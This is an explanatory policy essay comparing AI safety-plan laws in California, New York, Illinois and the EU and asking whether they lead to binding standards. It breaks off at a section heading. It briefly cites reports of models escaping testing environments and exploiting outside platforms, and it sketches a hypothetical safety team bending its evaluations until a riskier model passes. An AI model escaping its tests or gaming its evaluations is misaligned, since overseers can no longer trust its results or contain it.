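# Whether mandated AI safety plans lead to binding safety standards or take their place

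## What AI safety-plan laws require and what a binding standard would add

The companies that train the most capable general AI models, known in law as frontier developers, write safety plans that set out how they will look for dangerous abilities in a new model and what they will do if they find them. They started doing this voluntarily. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) describes the practice in its findings as already an industry norm among major developers, and makes it a legal duty for the largest of them. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, and the European Union reaches a similar result through its AI Act and an accompanying code of practice. The American statutes call the plan a "frontier AI framework". Under all of these laws, the company must have a plan and follow it, but it decides most of what the plan contains.

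People disagree about where AI safety-plan laws will lead, even when they agree on what the laws contain. Some expect regulators to learn good practice from the plans and then set binding standards. Under a binding standard, a public authority rather than the company decides which particular safeguard, test, risk limit or outcome is required. Others expect plan laws to entrench company discretion and delay binding standards. Still others think plans are the right way to regulate AI and should be kept.

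### Three ways to write a safety rule

The usual vocabulary comes from *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003), which sorts rules by the stage of a firm's work at which government intervenes. A firm plans, acts, and then produces results, some of which (pollution, injuries) affect other people. Under technology-based regulation, government intervenes at the acting stage by specifying the equipment or procedure. Under performance-based regulation, it intervenes at the results stage by setting the outcome, and leaves the means to the firm. Under management-based regulation, it intervenes at the planning stage by requiring the firm to analyse its own risks and write a plan to control them, but specifies neither the safeguard nor the outcome.

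All the AI laws cover the risk that a model helps someone make a biological weapon, and this risk can illustrate the different kinds of rule. A technology-based rule might require every frontier developer to remove a published list of virology papers from its training data and run a filter that blocks questions about growing certain pathogens. A performance-based rule might forbid the release of any model that, in a trial run by a government laboratory, raises untrained people's success rate on a fixed set of laboratory-planning tasks by more than ten percentage points over what they achieve with a search engine. Both of these rules are hypothetical. A management-based rule would require the developer to decide how much help is too much, write down how it will test for that and what it will do if a model reaches that point, publish the document, and follow it. California's law is, in substance,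 a management-based rule.

An inspector can check for a filter fairly easily, but the list of papers goes out of date, and a developer with a better idea has no reason to pursue it. The outcome rule avoids these problems but depends entirely on the test. If the tasks poorly represent real weapons work, or if the testers fail to draw out everything the model can do, a dangerous model can pass. The planning rule's main advantage is that it needs no official list or test, but two developers can set different limits for the same hazard and both comply.

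Coglianese and Lazer also argue that performance rules are workable where government can easily measure the outcome or a close proxy, and that technology rules are workable where firms operate alike and their technology changes little. The case for management-based regulation is strongest where neither condition holds, because firms then know far more than the regulator about how their conduct produces harm.

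Frontier AI seems to largely fit the conditions under which Coglianese and Lazer favor leaving the limit to the company. Regulators cannot count rare catastrophes the way they count emissions, and the technology changes within months. The fit is imperfect, though, partly because there are few firms. The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU code's safety chapter, in a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would fall under its obligations. Coglianese and Lazer also count a closely correlated proxy as a measure of outcome, so a reliable test of biological assistance would weaken the argument for leaving the limit to the company. Their analysis assumes a government that wants the socially best rule, so it is a much better guide to which form of regulation works best at a given moment than to what legislators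 do after passing a plan law.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act is a form of management-based regulation, although its name might suggest that it only requires disclosure. Coglianese and Lazer count even disclosure as an elementary form of such regulation when it is meant to change how managers behave, and the California law also requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. By contrast, the Massachusetts toxic-chemicals law they describe required firms to write plans but not to follow them, and the public could not read the plans.

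### What the four regimes require

The table sets out the three state laws and the EU chapter, using terms from the legal texts. The New York terms come from the amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which replaced the body of the RAISE (Responsible AI Safety and Education) Act. The Illinois terms come from the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, and the EU terms come from the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (2025).

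| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended | Illinois, SB 315 | EU code, safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Filing duty 1 January 2027; plan and audit 1 January 2028 | Published July 2025; Commission enforcement of the AI Act's model rules from 2 August 2026 |
| Who must have a plan | "Large frontier developer": a model above 10²⁶ training operations and yearly revenue above $500m | Same | Same | Signatories with a general-purpose model "with systemic risk"; the AI Act presumes this above 10²⁵ operations |
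| What the plan must contain | How the developer "approaches" ten topics | "In detail", how it "handles" the same ten | How it "approaches" the same ten | Risk tiers and reasons for them, safeguards for each tier, forecasts, who is responsible, how updates happen |
| Who sets the risk thresholds | The developer | The developer | The developer | The provider, within set criteria |
| Who checks | Attorney General; Office of Emergency Services receives reports | New office in the Department of Financial Services; Attorney General | Independent auditor every year; state emergency agency; Attorney General | The Commission's AI Office, with the unredacted plan; outside evaluators, with exceptions |
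| Penalty | Up to $1m per violation | Up to $1m, then up to $3m for each later violation | Same as New York | None in the code; fines under the AI Act |
| Can anyone block a release? | No | Not on safety grounds | Not on safety grounds | The provider must hold back if its own criteria fail; the Commission can demand a recall |

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) lists the start dates for the state laws, and the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* gives the date when the European Commission can begin enforcement.

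The ten state topics include thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors, cybersecurity for unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), incident response, internal governance, and risks from the developer's internal use of its models. A developer has to describe how it approaches "defining and assessing thresholds used by the large frontier developer". The legislature does not set the thresholds, so the developer complies by having its own and explaining them. Latham & Watkins point out that the California and New York topic on third parties likewise covers a commitment the company describes for itself and creates no duty to hire an auditor.

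All three state laws define "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, including "expert-level assistance" with a biological weapon. This definition determines which dangers the plan must address, but it is not a risk limit, because it does not prohibit a company from releasing a model that poses such a danger.

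California law holds an AI developer to its own safety framework, but the developer writes that framework alone and can change it. For example, if a company tests a new model and finds that it gives expert-level help with a pathogen, the company's obligations depend on what its framework says. If the framework commits the company to hold such a model back, releasing the model breaks the law, and the Attorney General can sue. If the framework commits it only to add a filter, adding the filter is enough. The company may change the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk is a separate violation, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

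New York's law is slightly stricter than California's on the same points. Developers must describe how they handle the ten topics "in detail", repeat violations carry higher penalties, and developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, against 15 days in California. The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The new office can also write rules. The bill says the office may consider further reporting and publication duties, but does not expressly empower it to set thresholds.

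The New York bill bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement covers names, addresses, owners and contact people, and developers also pay a share of the office's running costs. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. The requirement resembles a licensing scheme, but the office cannot refuse a filing on the grounds that the model is dangerous. Illinois has nearly the same provision.

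Illinois goes further by requiring an audit, which *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes as the first state mandate of its kind. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent third-party auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor sees unredacted material and reports on the developer's internal controls and whether it has substantially complied. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. This is independent verification, meaning assessment by an outside body that the law requires or the state recognises, and it should make a broken commitment much harder to hide. But the auditor's statutory task is to judge compliance, so the required findings would not oblige it to object if a company set its threshold for biological risk far too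 high and then kept to it.

The EU chapter is harder to classify. It is voluntary, and the European Commission describes it as relevant only to the small number of providers of the most advanced models. It offers them a way to demonstrate compliance with AI Act duties that bind them whether or not they sign, though signing is not conclusive proof of compliance. CSET, a Georgetown University policy research centre, regards the chapter as a minimum standard of practice that may indicate where global expectations are heading.

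The code still lets providers write their own risk tiers, but constrains them more tightly than the American laws do. It names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, the provider must define measurable tiers based on what the model can do, including at least one the model has not yet reached. The provider may proceed only if the risk is acceptable, and must justify that judgment and leave a safety margin for problems such as poor testing or safeguards that users get around. The AI Office receives the full plan within five business days of its approval inside the company, and a report on each model by the time the model goes on sale. The code does not require the office to approve either one. If the AI Office finds that the provider is acting in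 good faith and the provider submits an interim report, the full model report can arrive up to 15 business days late.

Two details in the chapter come close to a binding standard. The first is a publicly set minimum for security. Signatories set their own security goal, but it must cover at least insider threats and outside attacks by about ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million. The second is the recurring demand for "state of the art" methods, which the glossary defines as going beyond what providers accept as best practice. This minimum rises as industry practice improves, without legislators amending the text, but its content therefore depends heavily on what the industry does.

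### Four steps that an observer could date

Hardening is the change of a plan requirement into binding standards over time. To tell whether it is happening, it helps to look for particular events:

1. Fixed minimum contents. A public authority settles what the plan must say under each heading, for instance that every plan states a threshold for help with biological weapons and names the safeguard that applies above it.
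2. Fixed test methods. The authority names the test or procedure with which developers must measure the hazard.
3. Fixed risk limits. The authority sets the level of measured hazard, or of remaining risk, above which a developer may not release the model.
4. A public power to stop a model. An official can prevent a release or end one on safety grounds, whatever the company's own plan allows.

By this measure, the three state laws have taken part of the first step, since they specify a plan's headings but not its contents. The EU chapter has completed most of that step. None of the four regimes has taken the second step. The EU chapter sets demanding quality criteria for evaluations, such as reproducibility, and gives examples of suitable methods, including trials that measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task, but it does not prescribe a particular test for a particular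 risk. No regime has set a risk limit. Only the EU has taken the fourth step, and its power applies after a model has reached the market.

The EU case shows that the steps need not come in order. If officials can stop models but have no fixed limits to apply, they must judge case by case. Fixed limits without that power would depend on penalties for enforcement, and the penalties in the state laws are small. A $3 million penalty is at most 0.6 percent of a year's revenue for any company large enough to owe a plan. The Illinois audit is not one of these steps because it strengthens enforcement of the company's promises but leaves the company to choose them.

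### What "leading to" standards means

If a state passes a plan law in 2026 and a fixed limit on biological assistance in 2031, the sequence alone doesn't show that the plan law led to the limit. Without the plan law, an accident in 2028 might have pushed legislators to set a limit by 2029, in which case the plan law delayed the limit by giving them a reason to wait. Or, without the plan law, legislators might never have known enough to write a limit at all.

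A plan law leads to binding standards if it makes them more likely or earlier than they would have been without it, and substitutes for them if it makes them less likely or later. It may also do neither. The order of events is not enough to show which happened, because standards that follow a plan law might have come anyway, and a long wait without standards might have occurred without the law too.

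A plan law could make it less likely that a binding standard exists within the first few years than it would be without the law, because legislators wait to see how the plan law works. The same law could make it more likely that a standard exists by some later year, once regulators have learned enough to write a good rule. Whether that counts as leading to a standard or taking its place depends on the year by which the standard is needed. People who expect dangerous models soon will give the early years much more weight than people who do not.

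Historical comparisons are biased in both directions. If Coglianese and Lazer are right about when plan rules make sense, sensible governments choose them for hazards that are hard to measure, in industries whose firms differ widely. Binding standards would arrive late in those industries anyway, so a simple comparison with other industries will make plan laws look like substitutes for standards even when they don't delay them. Public alarm can also produce a plan law one year and a binding limit a few years later, which makes the plan law look like the cause of the limit when alarm caused both.

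The details of particular cases are more useful evidence. There is evidence that a plan law led to a binding standard if the officials who wrote the later standard took its limits from companies' plans, relied on data that only the plan law had given them, or used a power the plan law had created. There is evidence that a plan law took the place of a binding standard if opponents defeated a stricter proposal by pointing to the plan law already in force. A plan law could also displace much more if it replaced a stricter bill that was close to passing than if legislators would otherwise have done nothing.

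## The view that plans lead to binding standards

People who expect plan laws to produce binding standards usually start from the "evidence dilemma" described in the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, an expert assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. AI changes quickly, and governments have little firm evidence about its dangers. Governments that act now may choose ineffective or unnecessary measures, but if they wait for the evidence, the harm may come first.

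A law that makes companies publish safety plans seems useful because it produces evidence while the government is still deciding what to do. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) recommended this approach in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, under the slogan "trust but verify". Governor Gavin Newsom had asked for the report in September 2024, the month he vetoed a stricter AI bill, SB 1047. SB 53 passed a year later. In *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy and say it should not be the "final chapter" in how the United States governs advanced AI.

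The full argument is that companies know more than the state about what their models can do, and they pass some of that knowledge to a regulator through plans and incident reports. The regulator compares companies and learns which practices work better. Other companies come under pressure to match those practices, until everyone expects them as a minimum. Legislators or regulators then write the minimum into law.

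These reports don't defend every part of that chain. Bommasani and colleagues decline to argue for or against any bill, and Singer and colleagues claim only that better evidence will help policymakers decide. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) says most clearly that specific rules should come at the end, but it recommends this rather than predicting it.

### Getting the knowledge out of the companies

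Bommasani and colleagues support the first part of the argument with examples from two industries that knew more than they said. Tobacco companies privately confirmed that smoking was harmful while paying for public statements that stressed uncertainty. Researchers at ExxonMobil modelled future warming with 63 to 83 percent accuracy while the company publicly called such projections speculative. Bommasani and colleagues do not accuse AI companies of the same motives, but they find a similar gap in information. They cite a 2024 index in which major AI developers scored an average of 47 percent for openness about risks and 31 percent for openness about their efforts to reduce them.

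A duty to publish may not close that gap. A company can write a vague plan or leave out an incident. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that compliance is sometimes low even where reporting is mandatory, as with adverse reactions to vaccines. Somebody also has to read the reports, and Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that a federal cybersecurity agency will spend billions of dollars over ten years handling mandatory incident reports. They also discuss the charge of "transparency washing", or disclosure that changes nothing.

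They argue that disclosure needs support from outside testers, protected whistleblowers and a concrete plan for using the information. They recommend starting with a narrow list of reportable incidents and widening it as reports come in. They mention a small precedent, California's data breach law, which legislators have amended several times to cover more kinds of information as new threats appeared.

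Companies may not know the hazards either. *Regulation under Uncertainty* (Sabel, Herrigel and Kristensen 2018), a study of Norway's offshore oil and gas industry, distinguishes a regulator who lacks information that firms have from a situation in which neither side can foresee the hazard. In the second case, firms have no hidden knowledge to disclose in a plan. The regulator has to make them search for hazards and, because any search will miss some, report failures that could have led to a catastrophe. Firms then trace the causes, warn others, and update the design requirements for the next generation of equipment.

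This suggests that an AI regulator may learn more from incident reports than from plans. Incident reports can describe failures that nobody had thought of, whereas a plan is limited to what the company thought might go wrong. But incident reports work best when early failures are small, and some AI hazards may not cause small failures before serious ones.

### Five plans and one minimum

Comparing plans is hard to picture, so an invented example may help. Suppose five developers, A to E, have each published a plan covering the risk that a model helps untrained people grow a dangerous pathogen. Real plans use different words for similar hazards. Bommasani and colleagues quote an Anthropic threshold about models that could "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, and OpenAI's concern with models that could "meaningfully help novices create known biological threats".

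In the example, each developer tests its newest model in its own way and finds it below its own limit, so all five comply with the law. A regulator who reads only the plans can't tell which model is the most dangerous, so the regulator persuades all five to put their models through the same trial, in which people without laboratory training plan a fixed set of laboratory tasks. With only a search engine, 15 percent of the participants succeed.

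| Developer | What its plan counts as too much help | Success rate with its model in the common trial | Rise over search engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Novices succeed at twice the search-engine rate | 27% | 12 points |
| B | Success rises by 20 percentage points | 33% | 18 points |
| C | Model beats the average virologist on a written exam | 40% | 25 points |
| D | Company's expert panel finds the help "significant" | 22% | 7 points |
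| E | Success rises by 10 points in a trial run by an outside laboratory | 24% | 9 points |

The regulator learns that C's written exam is a poor test, because C's model stayed under the exam limit but gave novices the most help. The regulator also learns that an outside laboratory can run a trial with real people, because E already pays for one. These findings give the regulator a reasonable basis for requiring every developer to use the same test method.

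Setting the limit is harder. Three of the plans have limits that can be expressed in percentage points. E's limit is a rise of 10 points, A's is 15 (a doubling from 15 to 30 percent), and B's is 20. If the regulator set the limit at 10 points, A, B and C would have to add safeguards or hold their models back. At 15 points only B and C would, and at 20 only C. The regulator might choose the middle figure, 15, and defend it on the grounds that two companies already hold themselves to that or less.

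But the trial measures only how much a model helps, so it can't show that a 15-point rise is tolerable and an 18-point rise isn't. How much help is too much depends on how many people might attempt an attack, how many it could kill, and how much risk the public will accept. Comparing plans can show a regulator which tests work and which safeguards companies can afford, but the regulator still has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and companies will contest that decision.

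Companies can also influence the result, so a company that expects plans to become law has a reason to write a loose one. If A's plan had said three times the search-engine rate instead of twice, the three limits would have been 10, 20 and 30, and B's model would have passed under the middle limit of 20.

Bommasani and colleagues expect pressure in the other direction, a "race to the top", because a company with weak practices stands out if outsiders can see and verify what each company does. That seems plausible for a visible failure, such as refusing an outside trial that a competitor accepts, but less so for the choice between 15 and 20 points, which few customers or journalists would notice. The regulator could also ignore the middle figure and adopt E's limit, reasoning that a company competing in the same market already operates under it.

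The whole exercise depends on the common trial, and SB 53 gives no official the power to order one.

### The theory behind the argument

Two bodies of theory give different reasons why a state might begin by trusting companies and later adopt stricter rules.

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite's book *Responsive Regulation* (1992) describes enforcement as a pyramid. The regulator starts at the bottom with persuasion and, if a firm keeps resisting, moves up to warnings, fines and finally loss of a licence. They apply the same idea to whole industries. The state first lets an industry regulate itself. If that fails, it turns to "enforced self-regulation", in which each firm writes its own rules and the state approves and enforces them. If that fails too, the state writes the rules itself. AI plan laws are close to enforced self-regulation, although the American ones don't require the state to approve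 the plans.

In this theory, rules become stricter mainly because firms behave badly, and firms behave well because they believe the regulator can move up the pyramid. The American state laws are weak on this point because their fines are small and they give no power to stop a model on safety grounds. The best reply from supporters of this view is that legislators can add the missing powers, and that companies know this.

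Experimentalist governance puts more weight on learning. Dorf and Sabel (1998), in *A Constitution of Democratic Experimentalism*, set out the founding version, and Sabel and Zeitlin (2011), in *Experimentalism in Transnational Governance*, give a definition with four parts:

1. Central and local bodies, with outside stakeholders, set provisional goals and ways of measuring progress.
2. Local bodies have broad discretion over how to pursue the goals.
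3. In return, they must report regularly and take part in a peer review that compares their results with those of others who used different means.
4. Everyone periodically revises the goals, measures and procedures in light of the results.

Companies get discretion in exchange for reporting and comparison, so a law that grants discretion without comparison omits half of what companies are supposed to provide in return. The three state laws grant discretion and require some reporting, but none sets up peer review or requires legislators to revise the goals.

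The theory may also fit AI companies less well because the "local units" in much of this work are public bodies, such as national ministries and regulators, which don't profit from choosing a loose standard. The Norwegian study partly eases this concern, since Sabel and colleagues find a version of the same process between a regulator and private oil companies. But Norway's example gives less support for expecting fixed limits. The University of Stavanger's *Robust risk regulation in the petroleum industry* reports that a white paper that the Norwegian parliament approved in 2018 concluded that the existing regime should stay, with improvements. Under that regime, companies still make the detailed choices.

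An experimentalist system can work as its designers intended and never produce a fixed limit on risk, because the theory predicts that rules will change as people learn, and the changes could loosen them. Supporters of the theory can fairly answer that a minimum doesn't have to be permanent to be binding. If the regulator in the invented example required the common trial this year and a better one in three years, each requirement would bind while it was in force.

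### When to move from principles to rules

Schuett and colleagues give the most practical account of when the change should happen. They place requirements on a spectrum from broad principles ("AI systems should be safe and secure") to specific rules. They argue that a requirement should be specific only where people understand the risk and know what behaviour would reduce it. They also argue that the need for legal certainty favours specific rules. Where companies' interests diverge from the public's, Schuett and colleagues favour either specific rules or close oversight.

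Schuett and colleagues apply these tests separately to nine safety practices and reach different answers. They think the law can already be quite specific about what information developers must report. They recommend keeping requirements for the safety plans themselves abstract for now, because the risks are poorly understood, attempts to set thresholds are new, no best practice exists for dangerous-capability tests, and experts disagree about which safeguards are adequate. They also argue that legislators, regulators and standards bodies all lack the expertise to write detailed requirements.

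They therefore recommend that governments first require developers to follow broad principles, such as reducing risk to an acceptable level. They would have regulators and outside experts closely oversee how developers do this, possibly with officials based permanently in company offices, while governments urgently hire people who can judge the companies' work. They recommend making the rules more specific as best practices emerge and regulators gain skill.

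Schuett and colleagues' argument depends on seven assumptions. They assume that the risks are poorly understood and changing, that many safety practices are new, that developers are best placed to improve those practices, and that developers' incentives diverge from the public interest. They also assume that regulators have limited expertise and information, that regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules, and that developers can cope with legal uncertainty. They say that a more rule-based approach might be preferable from the start for anyone who rejects one or more of these assumptions.

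Some of the assumptions should weaken as the science improves, which would justify moving to rules. But regulators' lack of expertise won't go away on its own, because companies pay much higher salaries. People on Singer and colleagues' list of contributors have moved both into government and into AI companies. One member of the writing group now works at the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under SB 53. Another, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who also co-led the 2025 California report, is now at Anthropic. An adviser, Dean Ball, is at OpenAI.

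The American state laws are also weaker than the starting point that Schuett and colleagues recommend. The regulator they propose would enforce a general duty to keep risk acceptable and could correct a company whose plan fell short of it. California's Attorney General can enforce a company's plan, but the law sets no such duty against which to judge the plan. The EU code comes closer because providers must justify to the AI Office their judgment that a risk is acceptable. A regulator that does not have to decide whether plans are good enough gets less practice at the judgment that a binding limit requires.

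Regulation does not always move toward specific rules. Schuett and colleagues describe how American nuclear regulators began with detailed requirements for power plants and, from the 1990s, moved toward broader principles, because the detailed rules were burdensome and had not prevented accidents such as Three Mile Island. They also explain that AI may differ. The military developed nuclear technology first, so regulators started out knowing more than the industry. With AI, the companies know more, which is a reason to start with principles but doesn't guarantee that specific rules will follow.

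The final step, turning an expected minimum into a legal one, requires someone with the authority to do it. An earlier version of SB 53 gave the Attorney General power to write rules. *California's SB 53*, an explainer from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, notes that the final version replaced this power with recommendations from the state's Department of Technology to the legislature. Learning from California's plans therefore can't by itself produce binding standards, and each new standard needs another bill or a new grant of rulemaking power.

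Supporters of this view can answer that stricter proposals have arrived by another route. In November 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced proposals from the state's Government Operations Agency, which had consulted a group of outside experts and the Office of Emergency Services. The proposals would have the state, "not companies themselves", set baseline standards. The announcement cites dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. If that evidence came from reports made under SB 53, the proposals are a good example of a plan law leading toward binding standards. If it came from the press and the companies' own announcements, the proposals might have been made without SB 53.

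The other weakness of this view is that learning from plans takes time. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on control of frontier AI, warns that older oversight mechanisms were built for something slower, and for risks that people could describe in advance and mostly undo. Bommasani and colleagues make a similar point by comparing AI with seat belts. Volvo introduced the modern three-point belt in 1959, and the federal government required seat belts in new cars in 1968. They write that society has only a fraction of that time to settle the rules for AI, so it should start gathering evidence immediately. That is a good reason if the alternative is no law at all. If legislators could have passed a binding limit instead, the argument has to justify the years spent learning.

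## The view that plans take the place of binding standards

Critics of plan laws doubt that the years of learning will lead to binding limits. They argue that each company sets its own limits and can rewrite them, and that the regulator can punish a company for departing from its plan but not for having a weak one. Over time, they say, compliance staff, auditors and courts come to treat any company with a plan as safe, and by then officials lack the legal power to set binding limits and have little wish to do so.

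The text of the American state laws mostly supports the critics' claims about limits and punishment. But those claims show only that plans can be weak. A weak plan law might still be the best law that could pass, or an early step toward a stronger one. To show that plans take the place of binding standards, critics must also be right about how courts, companies and officials behave once a plan law exists.

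### A weak plan can be a lawful plan

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, set out the legal side of the argument in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025). Adoption beyond California was a real prospect. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, Governor Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states when he signed it. The bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, later said it would make a good national standard, as Broadband Breakfast reported in *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

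ARI calls SB 53 a good first step but says it lacks a way to verify that companies keep their commitments, a minimum quality for those commitments, a power for an agency to update the rules, and a power to act in an emergency. Without a minimum, ARI argues, a company could say in effect that "we do essentially nothing to assess or mitigate these risks" and still comply.

The official analysis of SB 53 gives this view some support. In it, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) explained that the bill prescribes no particular standards and simply requires developers to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. A company could presumably answer that it doesn't. However, the statute itself requires a developer to explain how it "approaches" each topic, which might give a court some room to reject an empty answer.

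Other laws that leave the details to companies often include a test of quality. *Regulation as Delegation* (2006), by the law professor Kenneth Bamberger, gives the example of a 2003 Federal Trade Commission rule. Financial companies may design their own data-security systems to suit their size and the sensitivity of their data, but the security must be reasonable. A company could therefore follow its own plan and still break the rule. New York's legislature included a similar test in the version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025. According to ARI, that version required companies to have reasonable safety protocols and to avoid releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. The 2026 amendment removed those duties.

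Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis*, from January 2026, scores SB 53 against ten principles. The law gets no more than "partial" on any of them, and only "vague" on safety, accountability and governance. The analysis concludes that SB 53 provides disclosure of intentions, whereas the principles call for verified compliance. The principles are the analysis's own, and SB 53 was never meant to cover some of them, such as keeping records of where training data came from. The low marks for safety and accountability therefore matter more than the overall result.

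Defenders answer that a company can't write whatever it likes, because SB 53 punishes false statements. That would catch a company that claimed to have run a trial it had skipped, but not one that openly said it runs no trials. The law may even encourage vagueness. An outsider can prove that a company broke a promise to hold back any model that raises novices' success rate by 10 percentage points, so it is much safer for the company to promise to "take appropriate measures". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that it is still legally unclear what counts as a violation of a company's own framework.

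A better reply from defenders is that publishing the plans exposes weak ones. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* argues that outside assessments of the plans could help regulators find gaps that call for more regulation, and could help investors and business customers judge the risks they are taking on. There are now enough plans to compare. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* counted at least 12 companies that had published or announced one, more than half of them in 2025.

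Exposure works best on things that outsiders can see. The same update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites a study of earlier voluntary commitments, which found that companies did best on labelling AI-generated content and worst on securing model weights. Outsiders can look for a watermark, but they can't easily inspect a company's internal security. ARI expects the same problem under SB 53, where enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Illinois's audits should help from 2028.

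### When having a plan counts as being safe

The sociologist Lauren Edelman developed the best-known theory of how a company's paperwork can change what the law means. In *When organizations rule*, Edelman, Krieger and colleagues describe a process they call legal endogeneity, in which companies' own idea of what the law requires becomes part of the law.

American law forbade employment discrimination but gave employers little detail about how to prevent it. Employers responded with grievance procedures, performance evaluations and anti-harassment policies. People inside companies, and later judges, came to see these as signs of compliance. Scholars call such measures symbolic compliance when they signal obedience while changing little of the conduct the law was meant to change.

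The grievance procedure is Edelman's clearest case. In work that Bamberger quotes, Edelman and colleagues observed that the right to a workplace free of discrimination became in effect a right to have a complaint resolved. A company can hear every complaint without changing its hiring, pay or promotion practices.

In 1998 the US Supreme Court gave employers a defence against some harassment claims if they could show that they had taken reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment, and that the employee had unreasonably failed to use the procedures on offer. The Court never held that a written policy was enough by itself, but the legal scholar Kimberly Krawiec finds in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003) that some lower courts treated it that way. In one 2002 case, an appeals court ruled for a Tennessee state agency because it had a policy, a complaint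 procedure the employee hadn't used and a two-hour training session.

People who hold this view fear that something similar could happen after an AI disaster. A developer would produce its published framework and clean audit reports, and the court would accept these as reasonable care without asking whether the company's threshold for biological help made sense. Krawiec, reviewing Edelman's *Working Law* (2016), names three conditions that encourage symbolic compliance: ambiguous law, no clear measure of outcomes, and legal intermediaries such as lawyers and consultants who interpret the law for companies. All three are present in frontier AI.

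The effect may also be weaker for AI safety plans. Edelman's theory came from an area with very many employers and steady lawsuits, which gave judges time to form habits. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so courts may see few such cases. Symbolic structures can also do some good. *Political Economy and Working Law* (2019), an essay on Edelman's book, argues that turning legal duties into management procedures does not always harm the law's aims.

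One proposal would have skipped the slow process and written the defence into law. *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* (Tolomia, 2026) describes Illinois's SB 3444, which would protect a frontier developer from liability for catastrophic harm if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published its safety and transparency reports. A company that carelessly caused mass deaths could therefore escape liability partly because it had published those reports. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the bill was a markedly weak approach and unlikely to pass. The frontier AI law that Illinois did enact, SB 315, requires audits. OpenAI's backing of SB 3444 is still good evidence that at least one large developer saw legal value in making published reports a defence against liability.

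#### Cosmetic compliance

Krawiec adds a motive to Edelman's theory. American law often reduces penalties for companies that have an "effective" internal compliance programme, but courts and regulators can't easily tell an effective programme from a good imitation. A company that profits from misconduct can therefore set up an imitation, keep the profits and face a smaller penalty if it is caught.

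The evidence Krawiec reviews is thin but tends to support this view. Only three large studies had tested whether the compliance programmes that federal sentencing rules recommend reduce lawbreaking, and none found that they did. In the most recent, companies with such programmes had more wilful and repeat workplace-safety violations, the kinds most likely to involve management. The researchers speculated that some companies used their programmes as cover, but companies with bad records may also have adopted programmes because of those records.

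Krawiec also criticizes Ayres and Braithwaite's responsive regulation and the experimentalist theories that supporters of AI plan laws rely on. Krawiec agrees with these theories that companies and officials negotiate much of what a law means after it passes. But Krawiec argues that every law leaves gaps, and that companies and the lawyers and consultants who sell them compliance services fill those gaps because they have the most at stake. Krawiec claims that supporters of cooperative regulation have paid too little attention to this stage, not that such regulation always fails.

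#### Regulation as delegation

Bamberger's explanation doesn't require bad faith. Congress often passes a vague law and leaves an agency to fill in the details, but American administrative law makes the agency give reasons and defend its decisions if challenged. Bamberger argues that a law telling companies to judge their own risks gives them the same kind of power without those controls. Monitoring and punishment don't work well either, because it makes little sense to ask whether someone has "complied" with an instruction to use their judgment.

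Bamberger uses the Nut Island sewage plant on Boston Harbor as an example of how judgment goes wrong inside an organisation. The staff were dedicated, close-knit and determined to keep the plant running within its budget. When the pumps wore out, the staff used more lubricant, and the plant released the oil into the harbour. When too much grit threatened the tanks, they limited the inflow, which sent untreated sewage into the harbour. Nobody recorded the diverted sewage as a plant overflow, because it had never entered the plant. Senior managers saw an efficient team and turned to other problems. The plant belonged to a state agency, so the profit motive can't explain what happened.

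An AI safety team could drift in the same way. Suppose a model's test results keep coming out just above the company's limit. The team drops a task that seems unfair, then changes how it scores partial answers, then averages over more runs. Each change has a sensible explanation, and an auditor who compares it with the company's procedures finds nothing wrong. The written limit hasn't changed, but the model that passes is more dangerous than the limit was meant to allow.

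Bamberger wants to keep this kind of delegation but make it accountable. His proposals include rules that direct managers' attention to particular risks, outside monitors who bring a different point of view, and agencies that teach companies lessons the agencies have learned elsewhere. The EU code's duty to justify risk judgments to the AI Office is a step in that direction.

### Evidence that plans block something stronger
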